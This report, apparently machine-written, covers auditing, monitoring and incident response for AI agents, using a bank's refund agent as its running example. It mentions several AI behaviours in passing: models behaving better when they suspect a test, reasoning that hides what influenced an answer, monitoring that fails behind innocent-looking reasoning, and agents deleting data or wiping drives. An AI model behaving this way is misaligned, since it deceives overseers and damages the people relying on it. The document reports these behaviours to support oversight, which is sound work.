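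Neither the agent nor the staff who run it should be able to alter the audit trail unnoticed. One common method stores a hash with each entry, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 500 also changes its hash and every later one, so an outsider who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. The hashes don't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. Auditors can test for missing entries by comparing the trail with the payment system's records. If the payment system made 6,000 refunds on a day when the trail lists 5,990, ten refunds need explaining.

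### Why a replay can give a different answer

An auditor may want to rerun the hotel claim to see whether the agent still refuses it. The answer may differ even at a temperature of zero, where a language model always picks the highest-scoring token. This happened in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a vast number of such sums for every token.

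The order of the sums depends on what else the server is doing. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that answers vary mainly because the load on a server, and so the batch size, varies unpredictably (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also found that a model's typical run rarely includes an operation affected by parallel calculations finishing in a random order, which many engineers had blamed for the variation.

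The resulting rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. They can then change which token ranks higher, and the model continues from a different word. If the two tokens at the refund desk were "booking" and "charge", the agent might refuse a claim at noon and approve the same claim at 3 a.m.

When He ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, he got 80 different outputs. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also cites this result. Rewriting the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 outputs match. The rewritten routines are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. In He's speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Morph, which sells code-editing models, gives a more recent overhead of about 34%.

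Thinking Machines Lab released its code, and two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added similar modes. These help organisations that run their own models. A bank that rents its model can't change how the provider's servers do arithmetic, so the provider would have to offer such a mode. Even then, an exact replay needs the same model version, software and type of processor.

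Auditors can still learn from inexact replays. They could give the agent the stored data, block any real payment and run the hotel claim 100 times. If the agent refuses 97 times, the original refusal was typical of how it treats such claims, but if it refuses only three times, the original refusal was unusual. The audit trail remains the evidence for what happened on 14 September.

### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

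Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who wants to know why the agent refused the hotel claim will naturally read these steps, which may contain a useful lead, such as a sentence in which the agent treats 10 July as the date of the charge. But a model's answer can depend on something that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's output reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

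More recent findings give little reason to expect improvement. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

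A reason that is missing from the text is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a customer's postcode influenced a refusal. If the agent mentions a real influence 25% of the time, and never mentions a false one, then finding no mention of the postcode lowers the chance only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%.$$

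An admission is more informative. If an agent writes that it will ignore the 60-day rule, the auditor has good reason to be suspicious, especially if the agent's tool calls match what it wrote.

Customers may not get a model's full chain of thought, because some suppliers provide only a summary. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, lists raw chains of thought among the kinds of privileged access the laboratory had to negotiate.

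Auditors get better evidence by changing one input and running the request again. They could delete the booking date from the hotel claim and run each version 20 times. If the agent refuses 19 times with the date and never without it, the date almost certainly affects its decision. The same method can test whether the agent treats customers differently because of a name or postcode. But it reveals the agent's general tendency rather than the cause of one past decision, and it covers only the influences an auditor thinks to test. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

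### Test results and live behaviour

The error rate an auditor measures in a test may not apply to the live agent, partly because the tested agent may differ from the live one. Suppliers sometimes use one product name for a series of model versions, so a test report without a version number may describe last month's model. The test may also use a different scaffold to connect the model to its tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that a better scaffold could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

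The test may also contain a different mix of requests from live use. Suppose the refund agent is wrong on 0.5% of simple claims and 5% of complicated ones. A test with 90% simple claims gives an error rate of 0.95%. If only 70% of live claims are simple, the live rate is 1.85%, almost twice as high, although the agent has not changed. Auditors can correct for this if they report the error rate for each kind of claim separately and know the live mix.

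Finally, recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is.

A random sample of past live decisions avoids all three problems, provided the audit trail is good enough for someone to work out the right answers. The auditors should draw the sample themselves, since a bank that chooses which decisions to submit can make its agent look better. But live samples contain few rare events, so a bank that wants to know how its agent would handle a sudden wave of claims after an airline's collapse would still have to construct a test.

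### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and record-keeping. The organisation decides which apply and must justify any it leaves out.

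An independent certification body reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the documented process. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. At the bank, the auditors might ask who can shut off the refund agent and examine a few investigations of wrong payments. They would not normally check thousands of refunds to measure how many were right.

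The standard requires the bank to choose measures of performance and act on the results, but it sets no maximum error rate. Two banks could hold certificates even if one bank's agent is wrong on 0.1% of claims and the other's is wrong on 5%. Like a safety integrity level, the certificate doesn't measure how often the system fails.

A certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope. A supplier might certify the team that develops its models but not the one that runs its customer service agents. Even a certificate that covers both teams doesn't cover the rules, permissions and databases that the bank adds. A buyer should therefore read the scope and the list of controls the supplier left out, rather than rely on a logo on a website.

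### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outsider can't answer any of the four questions without access, and the company being audited usually decides how much to give. AI developers have long let outside evaluators test new models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using the model internally. It also argues that such testing is too narrow, because many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

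In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators mostly study whether powerful models might evade human control, so a bank won't learn from their reports how often an agent miscounts days. The terms of their access still matter more widely because they are unusually detailed public examples of how much an AI company will let outsiders see and publish.

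Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms for Apollo Research below come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Those for METR come from EconoTimes, and those for Transluce from Transluce.

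| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected evaluations and transcripts |
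| What the company may redact | Predefined categories of sensitive information, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other terms on publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

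METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. In the second, which METR and OpenAI had agreed only provisionally, it would test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work.

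OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to commission, although OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord.

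The rule about conversations could keep important facts out of the report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off during a training run. Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or the assessors could prove it another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

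Transluce has some protection against the same problem. It will publish what extra access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including the parts OpenAI removes from the public version, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management.

#### Conclusions without the evidence

The first major result shows how much evidence redaction can remove from a published audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, though this second finding was substantially uncertain. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic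 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the predefined categories that EconoTimes describes.

When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026) declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The report shows that a competent outsider reached a conclusion, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

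An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms and was based only on an internal report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access see more secret evidence, so their report may be better informed but harder for readers to check. Readers should therefore ask not only whether evaluators had the right to publish, but also whether they could say what the company removed and how far their conclusions depended on it, as METR could.

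#### Payment and standards

Some evaluators depend on money from the company they examine. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot apart from computing costs, equipment and office space. This removes one reason to please the company, though an evaluator may still hope to be invited back.

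Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants apply established rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026): companies don't make standardised, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Her objection is much weaker for the refund desk, where a bank can claim that its agent is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions and an auditor can check by counting the errors.

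### What agent developers disclose

Most organisations that buy an agent can't send staff into the developer's offices, so they start with what the developer publishes. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56%. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a partial substitute at best, because it may leave out the tools and permissions through which an agent does damage.

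The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. A blank entry may therefore mean a developer did the work but kept the results private. The index also excludes specialised products, such as an agent that only settles refunds, and their developers may disclose more or less than the developers it covers.

A bank can ask for unpublished test results before it signs a contract, when it has the most bargaining power. It can also require the supplier to record which model version made each decision, give the bank's auditors the full log of tool calls, and announce changes in advance. If the supplier refuses, the bank may be unable to find out why its AI agent turned down a particular claim.

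## How AI incidents are detected, contained and reported

An incident can start without warning, so the people running the system first have to notice it. They then contain the damage, find and fix the cause, report to anyone entitled to know, and try to prevent a repeat. These stages are the same for any software, but detection changes most when the faulty part is an AI model, because the service can answer every request promptly while its answers get worse.

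### Detecting a silent loss of quality

Ordinary monitoring software detects error messages, slow replies and stopped machines. An AI refund agent that starts counting the 60-day refund period from the wrong date causes none of these, so someone has to check its answers. Finding a small drop in accuracy takes many checks.

Suppose the agent normally gets 98% of decisions right and a fault lowers that to 96%. The bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). It then needs this many checked decisions from before the fall, and as many from after it:

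$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.96 \times 0.04\big]}{(0.98 - 0.96)^2} \approx 1{,}140.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in square brackets is the variation due to chance alone. The denominator is the square of the fall, so detecting a small fall requires a large sample.

| Accuracy falls from 98% to | Checked decisions needed before, and again after | Time to check the second batch at 100 a day |
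|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | Under 2 days |
| 96% | 1,140 | 11 to 12 days |
| 97% | 3,800 | 38 days |

During those 11 to 12 days, the fall to 96% would produce about 2,300 extra wrong decisions. If years of checks have already established that the normal figure is 98%, the bank needs only about 480 new checks, which take five days.

Counting every decision reveals changes much faster. If the agent usually refuses 20% of 10,000 claims a day, chance moves that figure by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a jump to 22% would be clear the next morning. A wave of fraudulent claims could cause the same jump, so the count wouldn't show whether the agent or the customers had changed. To find out, the bank could run the same few hundred old claims through the agent every night. If many of the answers changed, the likely cause would be the agent or its supplier.

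### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and September 2025 while the service stayed up. Three separate faults overlapped:

| Fault | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic began releasing a fix |
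| A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out, certainly in Haiku 3.5 and possibly in other models | 25 or 26 August to 4 September, and to 12 September for Opus 3 |

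The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a few users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

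Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also spot-check changes and release them to small groups first, but neither step caught the problem. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

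An average can hide such a fault because only 0.8% of requests were misdirected. Suppose a misdirected request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. Overall accuracy would fall only from 98% to 97.84%, and by the formula above, a tester would need to check about 125,000 outputs from before the fault and as many from after to detect the drop. Comparing misdirected requests with the rest would take only about 40 of each. But nobody knew to sort the requests by server, and customers can't see which server answered.

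Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault appeared. The routing fix was still rolling out to customers who used Claude through Amazon. Anthropic had disclosed the faults in stages. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) notes that the company reported 56.5 hours of faults in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it announced those in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5.

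Anthropic responded by developing tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and by adding a check for out-of-place characters before each release. It also promised to test quality continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without exposing users' conversations.

### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had to publish a similar account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes:

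- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses for thought made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once, after an hour without use. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things and repeated itself. The fix came on 10 April.
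- On 16 April it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Users reported very different symptoms depending on when they worked and which features they used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some told the company they felt "gaslit" by its replies, and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

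The forgetting bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

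These faults were in the program around the model, so a test of the API would not have revealed them. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. Changes that might make the agent less capable will go out gradually, with a waiting period.

Both accounts depend on Anthropic's own records, but they are fairly credible because they are unflattering. Customers twice noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it. A bank that relies on its supplier to announce a loss of quality could wait a month to learn of it.

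### Containing the damage

Once the bank suspects a fault, it can limit the harm before anyone knows the cause. The mildest step is to withdraw the agent's permission to make payments, so it goes back to drafting decisions for clerks to approve. If the drafts are too poor to be worth reading, the bank can switch the agent off and use its fallback.

An off switch works best at the payment system, because an agent can't pay anyone once that system rejects its credentials, even if it ignores an instruction to stop or has already queued its next payments. The bank should test in advance how quickly a withdrawn credential stops working, since some systems accept one until it expires. If that takes an hour, up to 417 more decisions could take effect. Staff also have to find every running copy of the agent and every other credential it could reach, which was the weakness at PocketOS.

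An automatic limit can stop an AI agent before a person intervenes. Suppose an agent normally pays 60% of claims, or about 250 an hour. A limit of 330 payments an hour is well outside ordinary variation if claims arrive steadily. If a faulty rules file made the agent pay every claim, the limit would stop it after about 47 minutes and roughly 130 wrong payments. The limit would not catch a fault that paid the wrong people at the usual rate.

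A fixed model version would not have prevented either of Anthropic's incidents, because the faults were in servers, settings and instructions. The bank can also keep its own settings and instructions unchanged, but it cannot control the supplier's servers.

Rollback is usually the quickest repair when a recent change caused the trouble, and it ended the stray Thai and Chinese characters. It doesn't help in several common situations:

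- The harm has already left the system. Restoring last week's agent doesn't bring back money it has paid out or data it has deleted.
- There is no recent change to reverse. Customers may have started sending a new kind of claim, or the fault may have been dormant for months, as at Microsoft.
- The supplier has retired the old model, or has changed the servers that run both versions.
- The agent keeps notes between tasks, and the faulty version has written mistakes into them. The restored version will read those notes unless someone clears them.

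### Finding the cause and repairing the harm

An engineer can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software and trace it through the code. This is harder with a model, as Anthropic's compiler fault shows. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token, even at a temperature of zero. The chips calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then rank tokens differently, and the most likely token could be dropped.

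The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected the mismatch. Unknown to them, the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model settings. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but sensibly reversed the change there anyway, since a team doesn't need a full diagnosis to undo a change it suspects.

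Rare faults also take many replays to reproduce. If a fault strikes 0.8% of requests at random, 100 replays have a 45% chance of missing it entirely. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 375 replays, and even those won't reproduce the fault if they run on healthy servers. Investigators should therefore save a copy of the faulty version, with its settings and logs, before they repair anything.

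The bank then has to find the customers it treated wrongly. After 11 or 12 days there are about 114,000 decisions to check, which would take 9,500 hours at five minutes each. Instead, the bank could rerun the claims, as it does when testing a new model version, and have clerks check only those where the answer changed. If 3% changed, that is about 3,400 claims and 285 hours. Any mistakes that both versions make count towards the agent's normal error rate, not the incident.

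### Who must report, to whom and by when

Three sets of rules matter most for AI in critical systems. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research group of the same name) covers financial firms. The third is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

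| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI fault leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | No practical effect before December 2027 |
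| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | In force |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | The firm's financial supervisor | In force since January 2025 |
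| CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident; 24 for a payment | The cybersecurity agency CISA | Not in force |

#### The AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition of a serious incident. It is unclear whether the duty to report applies yet. The Act's *Article 113* brings it into effect from 2 August 2026 and does not list incident reporting among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include AI used in critical infrastructure, as National Law Review notes, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident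 reporting among the delayed duties. The most natural reading is that the duty exists but covers no systems until December 2027. Even then, it will not cover most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

Regulators also need more time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in late July 2026 that the European Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports, which had been due a year earlier. Only eight countries had named a contact point for the AI Act, three of them provisionally.

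The draft guidance covers losses of quality that go unnoticed. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists downtime and significant drops in accuracy among its examples of a malfunction. A drop in accuracy has to be reported only if it leads to one of the serious harms, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident. A company that took six weeks to notice an incident could therefore report it eight weeks after it happened and still be on time.

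Article 73 also affects repairs. A provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident. The rule doesn't forbid switching the system off, but it is another reason to keep a copy of the faulty version.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

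#### Banks and US infrastructure

The Digital Operational Resilience Act will cover more AI failures in the near future because it applies regardless of which technology failed. An incident generally counts as major if it affects a critical service and passes two thresholds, such as lasting more than 24 hours and costing over €100,000. If each of the refund agent's 200 extra daily mistakes cost a European bank €60, the losses would pass €100,000 on the ninth day. The bank would have to file its first report long before it was likely to know the cause, then an update within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The AI Act also accepts an incomplete first report. If a provider of a stand-alone high-risk system already has equivalent EU reporting duties, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights law.

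In the United States, the final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had already missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, and for now only federal civilian agencies have to report to it. The law may also not cover many AI failures once it takes effect, because it defines an incident as something that endangers systems or data without lawful authority. An agent that deletes a database with valid credentials may not fit that definition.

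Other US rules already apply in particular industries. A 2022 rule gives banks 36 hours to tell their main federal regulator about a serious computer incident, even if there was no attacker. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

### What the public record can teach

Regulators keep most incident reports confidential, so other organisations learn mainly from public collections. The AI Incident Database gathers press and public reports, and its editors group reports of the same event under one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news stories.

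The OECD's entries on Amazon show the risk of automating this. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* records Amazon's view that user error was the cause, but classifies the event as an AI malfunction. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* attributes the retail failures to poor review of AI-generated code, although Amazon has said that none of those incidents involved AI-written code. Both entries carry a notice that they don't represent the OECD's official views. The entries are useful for finding cases, but anyone who uses them to count causes will count disputed claims as facts.

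The largest collection focused on agents comes from Cyera, a data security vendor. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including both of those databases, press reports and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 verified cases, of which 188 caused direct harm to an organisation without an outside attacker.

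The three categories of harm hold 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference from the headline number of 188. Three of the cases involved bills of exactly $47,000 from agents stuck in a loop, so some of these may be retellings of one story. Several examples are complaints that individual users posted on GitHub, such as one about an agent that wiped much of a Windows drive after 40 minutes unattended. The collection is still good evidence about how agents do damage. Deleted data and code make up 65 of the 137 cases of real-world damage, more than any other kind, which supports putting the strictest controls on deletion.

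It is poor evidence about how often agents do damage. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when companies were adopting coding agents quickly. The number of public reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{tasks} \times \text{failures per task} \times \text{share of failures reported}.$$

The rise in Cyera's cases doesn't show whether agents are getting more or less reliable, because nobody publishes the total number of tasks agents do. If agents did 10 million tasks in one year and 27 failures became public, then did 100 million the next year and 135 became public, reports would rise fivefold, but reported failures per million tasks would fall by half, from 2.7 to 1.35. Even that fall would prove little if companies had become less willing to admit failures.

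Probably only a tiny share of incidents is reported. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and detecting and responding to one took hours or days. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey, and the incidents it counted include attacks. But even a tenth of that figure would imply far more incidents than the public collections hold. Halamish and Tokarev also expect many cases to stay hidden, especially exposed passwords and permissions that an agent quietly changed.

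Aviation encourages people to report mistakes and near misses by protecting those who do. Since 1976, US pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares anything with the FAA, and the FAA generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system therefore collects warnings from flights on which nothing was damaged, whereas collections of AI incidents consist mostly of failures too large or strange to hide.

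Voluntary safety reports don't give aviation a failure rate, and NASA warns against using them to calculate one. Aviation's rates come from compulsory accident investigations and records of hours flown. A confidential reporting scheme for AI could collect near misses, such as a delete command that a clerk refused to approve, along with the model version, the agent's permissions and the control that stopped the command. Calculating failure rates would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents perform, as Waymo does with the miles its cars drive.

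## What laws and regulators require

Reporting duties begin after something has gone wrong, but many rules also set conditions for using a system. How well those conditions suit AI depends on what they require people to show before the system goes into use and to maintain afterwards. It also depends on whether the rules can accommodate a component that may answer the same request differently from one day to the next, and that its supplier replaces every few months.

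The last question is the hardest because most safety rules are written for software that behaves the same way every time and changes only when its maker changes it. An AI agent built on a rented language model meets neither condition.

### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern AI systems in high-risk uses. These include use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interprets the Act's definitions, but it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

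The law firm summary McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains how narrow the draft's interpretation is. A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly against physical harm or damage. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that each country gives to essential operators under a separate directive. Two water companies could therefore run the same software, and only the one with that status would be using a high-risk system. The draft's examples show where the boundary lies:

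| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand, where other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently |
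| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Under this test, most of the forecasting tools that US utilities have adopted would fall outside Europe's high-risk rules. Excluding them is reasonable until a control room depends on their forecasts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the amendment, AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a grid operator stopped making its own forecasts and a wrong AI forecast could black out a hospital, the forecasting tool would arguably become a safety component, even if its software had not changed.

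The bank's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the high-risk category doesn't include payments. An agent that decided who could borrow money probably would be, since National Law Review lists credit assessment as a high-risk use.

### The AI Act's duties

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must assess its risks and document how it works before putting it on the market. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside assessor. Four of the Act's technical duties bear directly on reliability:

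- **Accuracy.** The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider has to state the level and how it measured it, but the Act sets no minimum.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically. The provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
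- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, and the organisation must give the job to people with the right training and authority.

A system that succeeds on average but fails unpredictably could breach the Act's accuracy duty, because it may not perform "consistently". The Act doesn't say how to test this. A provider could report the share of tasks completed in one run, which would hide the difference between an agent that fails the same tasks every time and one that fails unpredictably.

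Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for four months before it caused an email outage. If a similar fault caused occasional wrong decisions and nobody noticed for eight months, the earliest logs might already be gone.

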